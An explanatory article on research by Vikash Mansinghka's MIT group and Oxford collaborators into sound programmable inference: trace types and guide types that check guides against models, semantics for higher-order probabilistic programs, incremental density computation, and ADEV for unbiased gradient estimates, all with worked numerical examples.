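# Vikash Mansinghka's group on formal semantics and sound programmable inference

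## How can a probabilistic program run without error and still give a wrong answer?

A probabilistic program makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution. Statisticians and AI researchers write such programs to model things they cannot observe directly, then use software to work out what their data imply about those things. Vikash Mansinghka leads a research group called the Probabilistic Computing Project at MIT, where, according to MIT's profile *Vikash Mansinghka*, he is a principal research scientist in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. With Alexander Lew, Marco Cusumano-Towner and others, he has worked on proving that probabilistic programs compute what they should. Proof matters more here than in most software because the output is random and errors in it are seldom obvious.

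### A model of an election poll

Suppose a poll of 100 voters in a two-way race comes out 51 to 49. Sam Staton, a computer scientist at Oxford, uses a program of a few lines to work out how likely the leading candidate is to win (Staton, in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*). The program draws the candidate's true vote share uniformly between 0 and 1. It then draws 100 votes, each of which goes to the candidate with that probability, and returns the votes along with whether the share was above one half. Each run produces a trace, which records all the random choices in that run, here one vote share and 100 votes.

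So far this is only a simulator. Learning from the poll requires conditioning the program on it. The crudest method is to run the program millions of times, discard every run in which the simulated poll was not 51 to 49, and count the wins among the rest. With a uniform vote share, every tally from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so about one run in 101 is kept. The candidate wins in 58 percent of those runs. Their vote shares follow the posterior, the distribution over the unknown quantities given the data. Inference means computing the posterior or some quantity that depends on it.

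A model this small can be solved with algebra. The posterior density of the vote share v is proportional to v⁵¹(1 − v)⁴⁹, a standard curve with known properties. In general, Bayes' rule gives the posterior of the unknowns x given data y as p(x, y) divided by p(y), and p(y), called the evidence, is a sum or integral over everything the program might have done. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difficulty of Bayesian inference to that integral. One of its examples is a program that generates Captchas, the distorted strings of letters that websites use to keep out bots. Conditioning the program on an image should recover the letters, but just summing over the possible strings takes exponential time. Running the program many times and discarding the runs that don't match the image wouldn't work either, because almost no simulated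 image would match the real one pixel for pixel. Inference in such programs therefore has to be approximate.

### Four families of inference algorithm

Importance sampling relies on a guide program (also called a proposal), a second program that proposes values for the model's random choices. The algorithm draws a trace x from the guide and gives it the weight p(x, y)/q(x), where q(x) is the guide's probability, or probability density, for that trace. Traces that the guide produces too often therefore count for less. The average weight is an unbiased estimator of the evidence, meaning its expected value is exactly p(y) for any number of samples. But weighted averages of other quantities, such as the mean vote share, are right only in the limit of many samples.

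Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a sequence of traces, each a random modification of the one before. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the algorithm proposes a change and uses the model and the proposal to compute an acceptance ratio, which determines the probability of accepting the change. If it rejects the change, it keeps the old trace. The main requirement is that the posterior be stationary, meaning that if the current trace is a draw from the posterior, so is the next one. For the sequence to converge to the posterior from any starting trace, it must also be able to reach every region where the posterior has probability.

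Sequential Monte Carlo advances many partial runs of a program through the data piece by piece. After each piece, it weights the runs by how well they fit and then resamples them, duplicating runs that fit well and dropping those that fit poorly. Wood, van de Meent and Mansinghka (2015), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Programming Inference*, used sequential Monte Carlo inside an MCMC algorithm for probabilistic programs, which let a single step change many random choices at once. A correct sequential Monte Carlo algorithm, much like a correct importance sampler, gives an unbiased estimate of the evidence with any number of runs and converges to the posterior as that number grows.

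Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The user writes a guide with adjustable parameters, and the software tunes them to bring the guide as close as possible to the posterior. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over draws from the guide, where p now stands for the posterior. Correctness is a weaker guarantee here, because even the best guide in the family may match the posterior poorly. One can still hope to prove that the divergence is well defined and that the software's estimates of its gradient are right on average. ADEV, the group's later method for differentiating programs that make random choices, addresses the correctness of the gradient estimates.

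### Why users program the inference

No known inference algorithm works well on all models, as Wang, Hoffmann and Reps point out in *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (2021), and the choice of guide can decide whether inference is practical at all. This complicates the early hope that a scientist would write the model and the language would handle the inference. Picture, one of the lab's earlier languages, reconstructs three-dimensional faces from single photographs. In an interview about it, Gradient Flow's *Introducing model-based thinking into AI systems*, Mansinghka likewise explained that such problems are hard and varied enough that the user has to give the machine hints about how to search.

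Gen, which Cusumano-Towner created within Mansinghka's project, is built around this idea of programmable inference, so users write or adapt the inference algorithm as well as the model. Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues (2018) presented it in *Gen* as a language for "end-user customization and optimization of inference". A user can write the guide as ordinary code and combine neural networks, variational inference, sequential Monte Carlo and MCMC in one algorithm without changing the compiler. According to the project's website, Gen, the system handles the tricky mathematics, such as computing densities and weights.

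Gen can still correctly compute a weight from a guide that should not be paired with the model, because the division p/q works anyway. Lew, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2020), in *Trace types and denotational semantics for sound programmable inference in probabilistic languages*, warn that it is easy to write programs that "appear to run correctly but produce incorrect results". Specialists make such mistakes too. Ścibior, Kammar and colleagues (2018), in *Denotational Validation of Higher-Order Bayesian Inference*, recall that an early version of lightweight Metropolis–Hastings, a general-purpose algorithm for probabilistic programs, had an incorrect acceptance ratio.

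### A guide that misses part of the target

The simplest silent error involves no data and only one random choice. In this example, the target is the exponential distribution with rate 1, which has density e⁻ˣ for every positive x and mean 1. The guide draws x uniformly from (0, 1), where its density is 1, so the importance weight of a draw is e⁻ˣ/1 = e⁻ˣ.

With no data to account for, the evidence is the total probability of the target, so the average weight ought to be 1. But the guide only ever produces values between 0 and 1, and the average weight tends to

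∫₀¹ e⁻ˣ dx = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632.

The estimated mean is the weighted average of the draws, which tends to

∫₀¹ x e⁻ˣ dx ÷ ∫₀¹ e⁻ˣ dx = (1 − 2/e) ÷ (1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.418.

That is the mean of an exponential distribution restricted to values below 1. Values above 1 hold 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the target's probability, but they are never drawn, so reweighting cannot recover them.

More samples make the wrong answer look more certain. After a million draws, the standard error of the average weight is about 0.0002, so the estimate of 0.632 looks precise. The program doesn't crash, and the weights all lie between 0.37 and 1, with no outliers. A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, estimates how many equally weighted draws would be as informative as the weighted ones. Here it is 92 percent of the actual number of draws, which most practitioners would take as a sign of an excellent guide.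 An alert user could notice the error in this toy case because the average weight should be 1, but with real data the correct value is p(y), which is unknown and often what the user wants to estimate.

The guide fails the condition of absolute continuity, which requires it to give positive probability to every set of outcomes that has positive probability under the target. The target puts probability 1/e on values above 1, and the guide puts none there. If the guide is instead an exponential distribution with rate 1/2, the weights become 2e⁻ˣᐟ² and their average is exactly 1. An exponential guide with rate 3 also satisfies the condition, but it draws large values of x so rarely, and they get such large weights, that the weights have infinite variance and the estimates converge very slowly.

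Variational inference needs the reverse condition, that the guide stay inside the region where the posterior has probability. Otherwise, the divergence is infinite. The uniform guide meets this condition, and its divergence from the exponential target is 1/2. A normal guide does not, because it sometimes produces negative numbers, but it is legitimate for importance sampling, where negative draws receive weight zero. The mistake is easy to make partly because whether a guide is acceptable depends on the algorithm that will use it. Wang and colleagues avoid the question of direction by requiring the model and guide to have the same set of possible traces.

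This kind of error is easy to see in a one-line guide but harder to spot in longer programs, as an example from Wang and colleagues illustrates. Their model draws a positive number x and, only if x is at least 2, a second number y between 0 and 1. One faulty guide draws x from a Poisson distribution, which yields only whole numbers, and omits y whenever x exceeds 10. Both lines look reasonable in isolation. To catch the errors, a programmer has to compare the branches of the model and the guide, and the range of every random choice in each.

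### What it takes to prove an algorithm right

The answer 0.418 can be wrong only if there is a right answer that doesn't depend on any algorithm. That answer is well known for the exponential distribution, but for an arbitrary program someone has to define it. Staton, Yang and colleagues (2016) observed in *Semantics for probabilistic programming* that the more expressive languages had no exact formal definition. People explained these languages by the simulation algorithms that ran them. With only that kind of explanation, one can ask whether two algorithms agree, but hardly whether the simplest of them is correct.

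A denotational semantics supplies the missing standard by assigning each program a mathematical object as its meaning, built up from the meanings of its parts. Staton and colleagues work through a program that draws true with probability 0.25 and false with probability 0.75, then scores the run by how well it fits a datum, with 5 for true and 2 for false. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 1.25 for true and 1.5 for false. Their sum, 2.75, is the evidence, and dividing 1.25 by it gives true a posterior probability of 5/11, or about 0.45. Both the evidence and the posterior follow from the text of the program alone, before anyone has chosen an algorithm. Programs that look different can also have the same meaning. For example, drawing from a normal distribution centered on zero and testing whether the result is positive means the same as tossing a fair coin.

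A soundness proof connects an algorithm's output to this meaning, for example by showing that the output is right on average or in the limit. For sequential Monte Carlo, Staton and colleagues prove that one can stop a program after a score, normalize, resample and continue without changing the posterior that the whole program denotes. Their equation treats zero evidence and infinite evidence as separate cases. When the evidence is infinite, a program can also run without error and give a worthless answer. For example, a program might draw x from the exponential distribution with rate 1 and score the run by eˣ. The true average score is infinite, so there is no posterior to approximate. But any finite number of runs will produce a finite average, which tends to grow slowly as runs are added. The semantics assigns this program an explicit error value.

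Ścibior and colleagues extended the method to whole algorithms. They split sequential Monte Carlo and MCMC into small reusable transformations and proved that each preserves the distribution, so correct parts can be combined into a correct algorithm. Such theorems depend on hypotheses, which for importance sampling include absolute continuity. When users write their own guides, this hypothesis must be checked for every new pair of programs. Lew, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues automated the check with a type checker, using types that describe which traces a program can produce.

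### Programs that pass functions around

Functions posed a further obstacle to defining what probabilistic programs mean. Ordinary probability theory rests on measurable spaces, each of which is a set together with a list of the subsets that have a probability. This works for numbers, lists and truth values, but probabilistic programs also handle functions and sometimes draw them at random. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a program picks a slope and an intercept, returns the straight line they define as a function, and conditions on five data points. The posterior is a distribution over functions. Inference code handles functions all the time, since an inference algorithm is naturally a function that takes a model as its argument.

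Giving such programs a meaning requires a measurable space of functions in which applying a function f to a number r is a measurable operation. Robert Aumann proved that no such space exists for the measurable functions from real numbers to real numbers, whichever sets of functions one chooses to count as measurable.

Heunen and colleagues got around this by starting with the ways of generating random elements and using them to define which subsets have probabilities. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a chosen collection of functions from the real numbers into X, which are the permitted ways of turning a random real number into a random element of X. The collection must contain every constant function. If it contains a function, it must also contain any function made by first transforming the real number measurably and then applying the original function. Finally, if the real line is cut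 into countably many measurable pieces and a permitted function is used on each, the combined function must also be in the collection.

This makes function spaces easy to define. A way of generating random functions is permitted if the combined operation of generating a function and applying it to an argument is permitted, so application behaves well by definition. For real numbers and other everyday data, the new spaces agree with the old theory, and every integral reduces to an ordinary integral over the real line, so familiar calculations like the one that gave 0.632 don't change.

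### The collaboration between MIT and Oxford

Staton co-wrote all three of these semantic papers and later worked with the MIT group on *ADEV* (Lew, Huot and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors included Lew and Mansinghka at MIT and Mathieu Huot, then at Oxford with Staton. Huot had moved to MIT by the time of *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (Becker, Lew and colleagues, 2024). Lew, a member of Gen's core team, wrote a doctoral thesis under Mansinghka and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. The thesis, *Automatic Integration and Differentiation of Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, 2025), develops program transformations for integrals, density ratios and derivatives, proves them correct, and builds them into extensions of Gen. Lew has since moved to Yale, and the conference profile *Alexander K. Lew* lists a 2026 paper on making programmable inference more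 efficient.

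## How can a type checker rule out unsound inference?

A type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects it if the parts don't fit together, for example if one line tries to add a number to a truth value. Ordinary types describe only the value a piece of code returns, which isn't enough to catch a bad guide. One program might draw a single number from a normal distribution while another draws two and returns their sum. Both return a real number, but their traces have different shapes. Lew and colleagues therefore let the type of a probabilistic program also describe the traces it can produce, because inference algorithms often work on traces. They combined these trace types with a denotational semantics, so that any inference program the checker accepts is sound. The lab's GitHub account hosts a small prototype in the programming language Haskell, probcomp's *haskell-trace-types*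 (2020).

### From program text to trace type

*Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (Zaiser, Czenszak, Lew, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2026) sets out the typing rules for a later version of the system. In that version, a probabilistic program has a type of the form P σ τ, where τ is the type of the value it returns and σ is its trace type. Traces are records in which each random choice has a label.

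The checker builds σ from the program text, piece by piece. Code that makes no random choices gets the empty record. Drawing y from a normal distribution gives {y : ℝ}, where ℝ stands for the real numbers. When one piece of code follows another, the checker merges their records and rejects the program if they share a label. A loop gets a list type, with one entry for each pass. If the number of passes is random, the length of the list records it. Under these rules, the election program from the previous section has the trace type {share : ℝ, votes : List {vote : 𝔹}}, where 𝔹 stands for true or false.

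A program of type P σ τ denotes a pair (μ, f), where μ is a probability distribution over traces of type σ and f is an ordinary function that turns a trace into a return value. For the poll, μ is a distribution over every combination of a vote share and 100 votes, and f reads the votes and checks whether the share exceeds one half. To run two programs in sequence, one draws a trace from the first, applies its f to get a return value, uses that value to pick the distribution of the second trace, and joins the two traces. Because all the randomness is in μ, a model and a guide can be compared through their traces even when they return different things.

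Branches are harder to type when they draw different numbers of samples. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) uses a simpler system, in which a trace type is a list of distributions. In its example, one branch has the trace type [N] and the other [E, E], where N and E are distributions, so no single list describes both. The 2026 language avoids the problem by letting "if" choose only between values. A program can use "if" to pick the mean of a normal distribution, but not to decide whether to draw another variable.

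A programmer can get around this with a loop that runs either zero times or once. Suppose a model draws x and then draws y only if x is at least 2. If the model is written with a loop, its trace type is {x : ℝ, ys : List {y : ℝ}}. But this type allows a trace with x = 1 and five values of y, which the model can never produce. The type describes how the data are stored but no longer specifies which traces are possible.

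### Comparing the guide with the model

The previous section's faulty importance sampler had an exponential target and a uniform guide. If ℝ is the only type for real numbers, both programs have the trace type {x : ℝ}, so comparing their types does not reveal the error. This is not a problem for the 2026 system, which uses trace types mainly to describe changes to traces, but a checker meant to guarantee absolute continuity needs finer types.

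Wang and colleagues define separate types for the real numbers, the positive reals, the interval from 0 to 1, the natural numbers and a few other sets. The type of each built-in distribution specifies exactly which values it can produce. The target has type {x : ℝ₊} and the guide has type {x : (0,1)}, so the checker rejects the pair before sampling begins. It accepts an exponential guide with any rate, including rate 3, for which the weights have infinite variance. It can't rule out that guide because the types contain no information about how likely each value is.

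The comparison excludes labels for observed data because the guide proposes only the unknowns. The guide for the poll must have the trace type {share : (0,1)}. A beta distribution with parameters 52 and 50 passes, and it happens to be the exact posterior, so all its weights are equal. A guide that does not draw the share fails because its trace type is an empty record.

### What acceptance guarantees

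With the modular proofs of Ścibior and colleagues, the user must make sure that a custom guide suits the model. Lew and colleagues moved this check into the type system and established soundness properties for custom programs in all four families of algorithm. The families differ in what soundness means and in how much of it depends on matching traces.

For importance sampling, matching traces matter at one step of the argument. Let f be any non-negative function of the trace, and w(x) = p(x, y)/q(x) the weight. The average of w(x)f(x) over draws from the guide is

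∫ q(x) · [p(x, y)/q(x)] · f(x) dx = ∫ p(x, y) f(x) dx,

where both integrals cover only the traces with q(x) > 0. The right-hand side equals the integral over all traces if p is zero wherever q is, which the matching types ensure. Setting f = 1 shows that the average weight is an unbiased estimate of the evidence. Posterior averages are ratios of two such integrals, so the estimates converge to them as the number of samples grows, provided that the evidence is positive and finite.

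Wang and colleagues prove, for their own system, that the posterior and the guide are absolutely continuous with respect to each other if two conditions hold: the model and the guide are both well typed with the same type for the unknowns, and the observed data have positive density under the model. The same check therefore works for both importance sampling and variational inference.

In Metropolis–Hastings, the guide proposes a new trace x′ with density q(x′ | x), which may depend on the current trace x. The algorithm accepts the proposal with probability

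α = min(1, p(x′, y) q(x | x′) / [p(x, y) q(x′ | x)]).

Multiplying α by p(x, y) q(x′ | x) gives the smaller of p(x, y) q(x′ | x) and p(x′, y) q(x | x′), which stays the same if x and x′ are swapped. Moves from x to x′ are therefore as common as moves back, so the posterior is stationary. This holds for any proposal whose densities the software computes correctly. If the types also match, the proposal can produce every trace the posterior allows, so the chain can move from any of these traces to any other in one step.

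Practical MCMC programs often lack that property because they run several guides in turn, each changing only a few variables. For example, a guide that updates only a person's height and another that updates only their weight each miss most of the posterior, but together they cover it. In *Programmable MCMC with Soundly Composed Guide Programs*, Pham, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed an algorithm that checks whether guides run in sequence jointly have the same support as the model, meaning the same set of possible traces. In their evaluation, it detected both sound and unsound guides for programs that existing analyses could not handle.

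In sequential Monte Carlo, the guide at each stage must supply exactly the variables that the stage adds. When tracking a moving object, for instance, the first stage might have traces of type {x₁ : ℝ} and the second {x₁ : ℝ, x₂ : ℝ}, so the second guide must supply only x₂. The product of the stages' average weights is then an unbiased estimate of the evidence. The early stages must also not exclude anything that the final posterior allows. If the first stage gives some value of x₁ a density of zero, resampling discards that value and no later weight can restore it.

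Wang and colleagues call their guarantee for variational inference partial because it ensures that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is well defined, but not that other conditions the optimization needs, such as differentiability, hold. The divergence can also be infinite. For example, an exponential posterior with density e⁻ˣ and a guide with density q(x) = 2/(π(1 + x²)) on the positive numbers both have the type {x : ℝ₊}. Their divergence is the average of log q(x) + x under the guide, which is infinite because the guide has an infinite mean.

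### Guide types for branching and recursive models

According to Wang and colleagues, the 2020 type system cannot handle general conditional statements that affect which unknowns the model draws, and it is unclear how to extend it to recursive programs. In their alternative, the model and the guide are coroutines, programs that pause and exchange messages as they run. The guide draws each value and sends it to the model. Whenever the model reaches a branch that affects the unknowns, it sends the guide a message indicating which branch it took.

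A guide type describes the permitted order of these messages. For their model that draws a positive x and then, only if x is at least 2, a y between 0 and 1, the type is

ℝ₊ ∧ (1 & (I ∧ 1)).

Here I is the interval from 0 to 1, ∧ means that the guide sends a value and continues, & means that the guide receives the model's choice of branch, and 1 means that no messages remain. So the guide sends a positive number, receives the branch choice, and then either stops or sends one more number. The faulty Poisson guide from the previous section breaks this protocol twice. It sends a natural number where the type requires a positive real, and whether it sends y does not depend on the model's branch.

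The exchange also yields the importance weights. In the example, the model's density for x is xe⁻ˣ, and a sound guide uses e⁻ˣ. Both sample y only in the second branch, where the model's density is 3y² and the guide's is uniform. An observation z is normal with standard deviation 1 and mean −1 in the first branch or y in the second. Suppose z is 0.8. If the guide sends x = 1, the model takes the first branch, and the weight is 1 times the normal density at a distance of 1.8 from the mean, or about 0.079. If the guide sends x = 3 and then y = 0.9, the weight is 3 × 2.43 × 0.397, or about 2.89.

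A guide may still branch where the model does not. In one of the paper's examples, a regression with outliers, the MCMC guide checks whether the old trace marked a data point as an outlier and proposes the opposite with probability 0.9. The checker accepts this guide because both branches send one truth value.

For recursion, Wang and colleagues give each procedure a type with a placeholder X for the messages still to come after the call returns. Their example generates random arithmetic expressions. Each call draws a number between 0 and 1 and compares it with a fixed threshold k, then either stops with a random constant or calls itself twice to make the two sides of a sum. Its type is

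E[X] = I ∧ ((ℝ ∧ X) & E[E[X]]).

The nested E[E[X]] represents the two calls, since what the second call needs comes after the first has finished. An algorithm infers these types, so users don't have to write them. It works backwards from the end of each procedure, adding a message for every draw or branch.

The types do not guarantee that a program halts. The expression generator draws its stopping probability k with density 3k². When k is below one half, each call makes more than one further call on average, and the recursion may continue forever. Averaged over k, about 4.6 percent of the model's runs never end. The theorem still holds because it covers only finite traces, but an importance sampler that used the model's own distributions as its guide would hang on those runs.

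Wang and colleagues compared the two systems on 29 benchmark models, 23 from the 2020 paper and six they added. Their language could express and type-check more of the models. It supports recursion and general branching, which the earlier system lacks. Type inference took several milliseconds, and the compiled code ran inference about as fast as handwritten code in Pyro, a widely used probabilistic language. The benchmarks include synthetic models and examples from the paper itself, so they are better evidence of which kinds of program the new types accept than of how often users need them.

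### Sound programs that a checker rejects

Any such checker also rejects some programs that would have worked. For the election poll, a normal guide with mean 0.51 and standard deviation 0.05 would give excellent importance samples. Values outside (0,1) are at least 9.8 standard deviations from the mean, and would get weight zero if they came up. But the guide's type is {share : ℝ} and the model's is {share : (0,1)}, so a checker that requires equal types rejects the pair.

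The type checker can also reject a guide because of code that never runs. Suppose a model draws an extra variable only if a positive number is negative. The variable never appears in any trace, but the model's type still includes that branch, so a guide that ignores it fails the check.

The guide types also have no type for a range that depends on an earlier draw. For example, a model might draw a from (0, 1) and then b uniformly between 0 and a. The programmer has to draw u uniformly from (0, 1) and compute b as a times u, which gives the same distribution.

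Guide types also fix the order of the draws, because the model receives its values one at a time. It might be sensible for a guide to sample a late variable first, using the data, and then fill in the earlier ones, but guide types don't allow that order. Labeled records don't have this restriction, since {x : ℝ, y : ℝ} and {y : ℝ, x : ℝ} describe the same traces.

### Weights from estimated densities

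All of these methods assume that the software can compute the densities of the model and guide exactly. This becomes a problem when a guide makes random choices that the model lacks, for example if it runs a randomized search for a good proposal. The extra choices appear in the guide's trace type, so it no longer matches the model's. Hiding them makes the types match again, but then q(x) is a sum over every way the hidden choices could have led to x, which may have far too many terms to compute. *Probabilistic Programming with Stochastic Probabilities*, a 2023 paper by Lew and others in the group, uses random estimates of the densities instead.

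Importance sampling remains unbiased if the estimated weight is right on average. But the weight contains 1/q(x), and the reciprocal of an unbiased estimate of q(x) is generally biased. Suppose a guide tosses a hidden fair coin and then draws x, whose density is 0.1 under heads and 0.3 under tails. Then q(x) is 0.2, so the correct reciprocal is 5. Tossing a fresh coin and using the density for that outcome estimates q(x) without bias, but the reciprocals, 10 and 3.33, average 6.67. Using the coin the guide actually tossed removes the bias. Given this x, that coin came up heads with probability 1/4, so the reciprocal averages 10 × 1/4 + 3.33 × 3/4 = 5.

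Absolute continuity matters here too. If heads could not have produced this x, the true density would be 0.15 and its reciprocal 6.67, but the same method would always give 3.33. More generally, a user can supply another program that proposes hidden choices for a given x, and that program must fit the guide much as the guide must fit the model. Estimated densities also work in Metropolis–Hastings if the algorithm keeps the estimate for the current trace until it accepts a new trace.

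Lew's thesis automates this approach by compiling a probabilistic program into code that gives provably unbiased estimates of density ratios such as p/q. Users can reduce the variance by using more computation. Inference with unbiased estimates can still be slow, because very noisy estimates may require many samples.

### Faster inference without recomputing everything

An inference algorithm may evaluate a model's density thousands or millions of times, often on traces that differ in a single choice. In a model that sorts n points into clusters, moving one point changes only that point's contribution to the density, but a simple implementation recalculates all n contributions. Gen saves work by reusing earlier results, but Zaiser and colleagues show that a bug in this feature made inference fail silently, as it did with the uniform guide, and return a wrong result on a simple mixture model.

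Their own system handles probability and the reuse of earlier results in separate compilation stages. The first stage turns the probabilistic program into an ordinary deterministic program that computes its density. This density program follows the original's steps, but where the original would draw a value, it looks the value up in the trace and multiplies a running product by that value's density. The second stage turns the density program into an "updater", which stores intermediate results. The updater takes a description of a change to the trace and returns the new density and another updater for the next change. The trace type determines which changes can be described. For example, a list allows insertions, deletions and edits to single entries.

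Zaiser and colleagues prove the two stages correct separately. Both proofs use logical relations, a technique that defines correctness for each type so that a proof can proceed part by part. The first proof has to show that the compiled program computes the density. This requires care for models with an unknown number of clusters, because the trace stores the clusters as an unordered set. Three clusters could have arisen in 3! = 6 orders and two clusters in 2! = 2, so the density needs a factor for the number of orders. Without it, any comparison of two clusters with three would be off by a factor of three. The second proof involves no probability and only has to show that an update gives the same answer as starting afresh.

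The speedup grows with the dataset. In the clustering model with n data points, some density calculations take constant time instead of time proportional to n, because the updater repeats the loop only for the point that moved. At that rate, a pass that proposes a new cluster for each point in turn takes time proportional to n instead of n². Zaiser and colleagues tested a prototype in Julia, the language Gen is written in, on a range of models and algorithms. The prototype's running time grew no faster with dataset size than Gen's, and for some models it grew more slowly.

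## How can a program that makes random choices be differentiated correctly?

Variational inference tunes a guide by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the guide's parameters in the direction that most reduces its divergence from the posterior. That divergence is an average over random runs of the guide, so the software has to differentiate an average. Engineers face the same problem when they tune a robot to maximize its average reward in simulation. Automatic differentiation (AD) turns a program that computes a function into one that computes its derivative. It works for deterministic programs, but applying it naively to a program that makes random choices can silently give a wrong answer. Lew and colleagues extend AD to expected values in ADEV, a method they prove correct.

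### A coin that misleads ordinary AD

Their example is a game with one coin, which lands heads with probability θ. Heads costs nothing. Tails costs −θ/2, a negative cost and therefore a gain. Raising θ makes each tails more valuable but also rarer. The expected loss is

(1 − θ)(−θ/2) = (θ² − θ)/2,

and its derivative is θ − 1/2. The best choice is θ = 0.5, where the player gains 1/8 per toss on average.

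Ordinary AD differentiates the return value along whichever branch the program took. The result is 0 on heads and −1/2 on tails, which averages to −(1 − θ)/2 and is negative for every θ between 0 and 1. An optimizer that follows this gradient pushes θ past 0.5 toward 1, where the player gains nothing. At θ = 0.8, the true derivative is 0.3, but ordinary AD averages −0.1. The difference of 0.4 arises because ordinary AD ignores θ's effect on the probability of heads. A small increase in θ turns some tails into heads, and the player gains 0.4 less each time that happens.

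### Why dual numbers are not enough

ADEV extends forward-mode AD, which replaces every real number in a program with a dual number, a pair containing a value and its derivative with respect to θ. The input θ = 0.8 becomes (0.8, 1), and the constant 3 becomes (3, 0). Each built-in operation then follows a rule from calculus. For multiplication, the rule is

(x, x′) × (y, y′) = (xy, x′y + xy′).

Squaring (0.8, 1) gives (0.64, 1.6), the value and derivative of θ² at 0.8. The translated program keeps the structure of the original.

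The obvious extension, translating a random program over ordinary numbers into one over dual numbers, loses derivative information. The probability of heads varies smoothly with θ, but the translated toss takes (0.8, 1) and returns heads or tails, neither of which can carry a derivative.

Lew and colleagues consider two other approaches that fail. One differentiates the probability of each outcome, but the outcomes can also change with the parameter. A program that returns θ with probability 0.3 and 2θ otherwise has an average of 1.7θ, so the derivative should be 1.7. Yet its probability of returning exactly 1 is zero except at θ = 1 and θ = 1/2, where it jumps. The other approach differentiates the average by summing over every path through the program. This gives the right answer, but a program with 100 coin tosses can have 2¹⁰⁰ paths.

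### Estimating averages and their derivatives

ADEV also differentiates averages, but it estimates them instead of computing them exactly. It translates each random choice into a procedure that takes the rest of the program as its input. Given an outcome, the rest of the program returns a dual number containing random estimates of the loss and its derivative, both correct on average. The procedure uses these to estimate the average loss over all outcomes and the derivative of that average. It can therefore account for θ's effect on the probabilities as well as on the loss.

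Users can choose between versions of the coin toss that have the same probabilities but estimate derivatives differently. One version enumerates both outcomes and weights them by their probabilities, which are dual numbers too. At θ = 0.8, the calculation is

(0.8, 1) × (0, 0) + (0.2, −1) × (−0.4, −0.5) = (−0.08, 0.3).

The expected loss is −0.08 and the derivative is exactly 0.3.

Another version uses REINFORCE, a standard estimator in reinforcement learning. It tosses the coin once and runs the rest of the program once. Its estimate is the derivative of the loss plus the loss times the derivative of the outcome's log probability. On tails, log(1 − θ) has derivative −1/(1 − θ) = −5, so the estimate is −0.5 + (−0.4)(−5) = 1.5. On heads, the estimate is 0. The average is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, the correct derivative, but the variance is 0.36, so reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes 3,600 tosses.

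Enumeration is clearly better in a program this small. But with n tosses in a row, it may have to run the end of the program 2ⁿ times, whereas REINFORCE follows a single path. Because users choose a version for each toss separately, they can enumerate a few important choices and sample the rest. They can also reduce REINFORCE's variance by subtracting a constant, the baseline, from the loss before multiplying. With the average loss of −0.08 as the baseline, the estimates become 1.1 on tails and 0.1 on heads. Their mean is still 0.3, but the variance falls to 0.16.

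### From single choices to whole programs

It is easy to say when a finished gradient program is correct: its average output must equal the derivative of the original program's average. But this definition makes no sense for a part of the program that returns a truth value or a function. The logical relation that Lew and colleagues use instead defines a correct translation as follows:

- For a real number f(θ), it is the pair (f(θ), f′(θ)).
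- A truth value outside any random choice cannot depend on θ, and its translation is the same truth value.
- For an estimate of a quantity L(θ), it is a random pair whose averages are L(θ) and L′(θ).
- For a function, it is one that turns correctly translated inputs into correctly translated outputs.
- For a probabilistic program, it is a procedure that, given any correctly translated rest of the program, returns a random pair whose averages are the overall expected loss and its derivative.

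The proof then proceeds by induction on how the program is built. Standard arguments show that combining correct parts gives a correct whole, so most of the work lies in checking the built-in operations. For REINFORCE, let p(x) be the probability of outcome x and l(x) the expected loss that follows it, both of which may depend on θ. Since p′ = p · (log p)′, the product rule gives

d/dθ Σ p(x) l(x) = Σ p(x) [l′(x) + l(x) · (log p(x))′].

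The right-hand side is the average of the bracketed expression over tosses, and REINFORCE estimates this average. Someone who adds a new estimator has to prove only this kind of statement about it, and the general theorem then covers every program that uses it.

If every random choice has finitely many outcomes, the theorem needs no further conditions. For any well-typed program from a parameter to a random loss, running the translated program on (θ, 1) and keeping the second component of the output gives an unbiased estimator of the derivative of the expected loss.

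### Continuous distributions

To draw x from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, a program can draw ε from the standard normal distribution and set x = θ + ε. This reparameterization trick lets the program store x and its derivative with respect to θ as the dual number (θ + ε, 1). If the loss is x², its average is θ² + 1, which has derivative 2θ. At θ = 1, the reparameterization and REINFORCE estimates of this derivative both average 2, but their variances are 4 and 30, respectively.

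Reparameterization fails if the program uses x in a way that isn't smooth. Suppose the program returns 1 if x ≤ 3 and 0 otherwise. At θ = 3, the derivative of its average is about −0.4. But with ε held fixed, a tiny change in θ almost never changes the result, so reparameterization estimates the derivative as 0. REINFORCE gets about −0.4 on average because it doesn't differentiate the comparison.

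ADEV's type system prevents this mistake by distinguishing two types of real number. A program must use numbers of type ℝ smoothly, but may use those of type ℝ* in any way. Reparameterized draws have type ℝ, and REINFORCE draws have type ℝ*. Comparisons accept only ℝ*, and a program can convert ℝ* to ℝ but not the reverse. Since θ has type ℝ, the program can't branch on it directly.

ADEV writes the expected loss as an integral of a function h(θ, s) over a random seed s, and its estimates average to the integral of ∂h/∂θ. This equals the derivative of the expected loss only if differentiation and integration can be swapped, which smoothness alone does not guarantee. For example, a program that draws u uniformly from (0, 1) and returns θ³u^(θ² − 1) has an average of θ, so the correct derivative is 1 everywhere. But for any fixed u, the derivative of the returned value at θ = 0 is 0, so the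 estimator returns 0 there on every run instead of 1.

The swap is valid if ∂h/∂θ is locally dominated, meaning that around each θ there is an interval, and a function m(s) with a finite integral, such that |∂h/∂θ| never exceeds m(s) in that interval. No such m exists around θ = 0 in the example. ADEV can output ∂h/∂θ as an explicit program along with the gradient estimator. Local domination is a verification condition that the user, not ADEV, has to check. According to Lew and colleagues, machine learning papers often leave such assumptions unstated.

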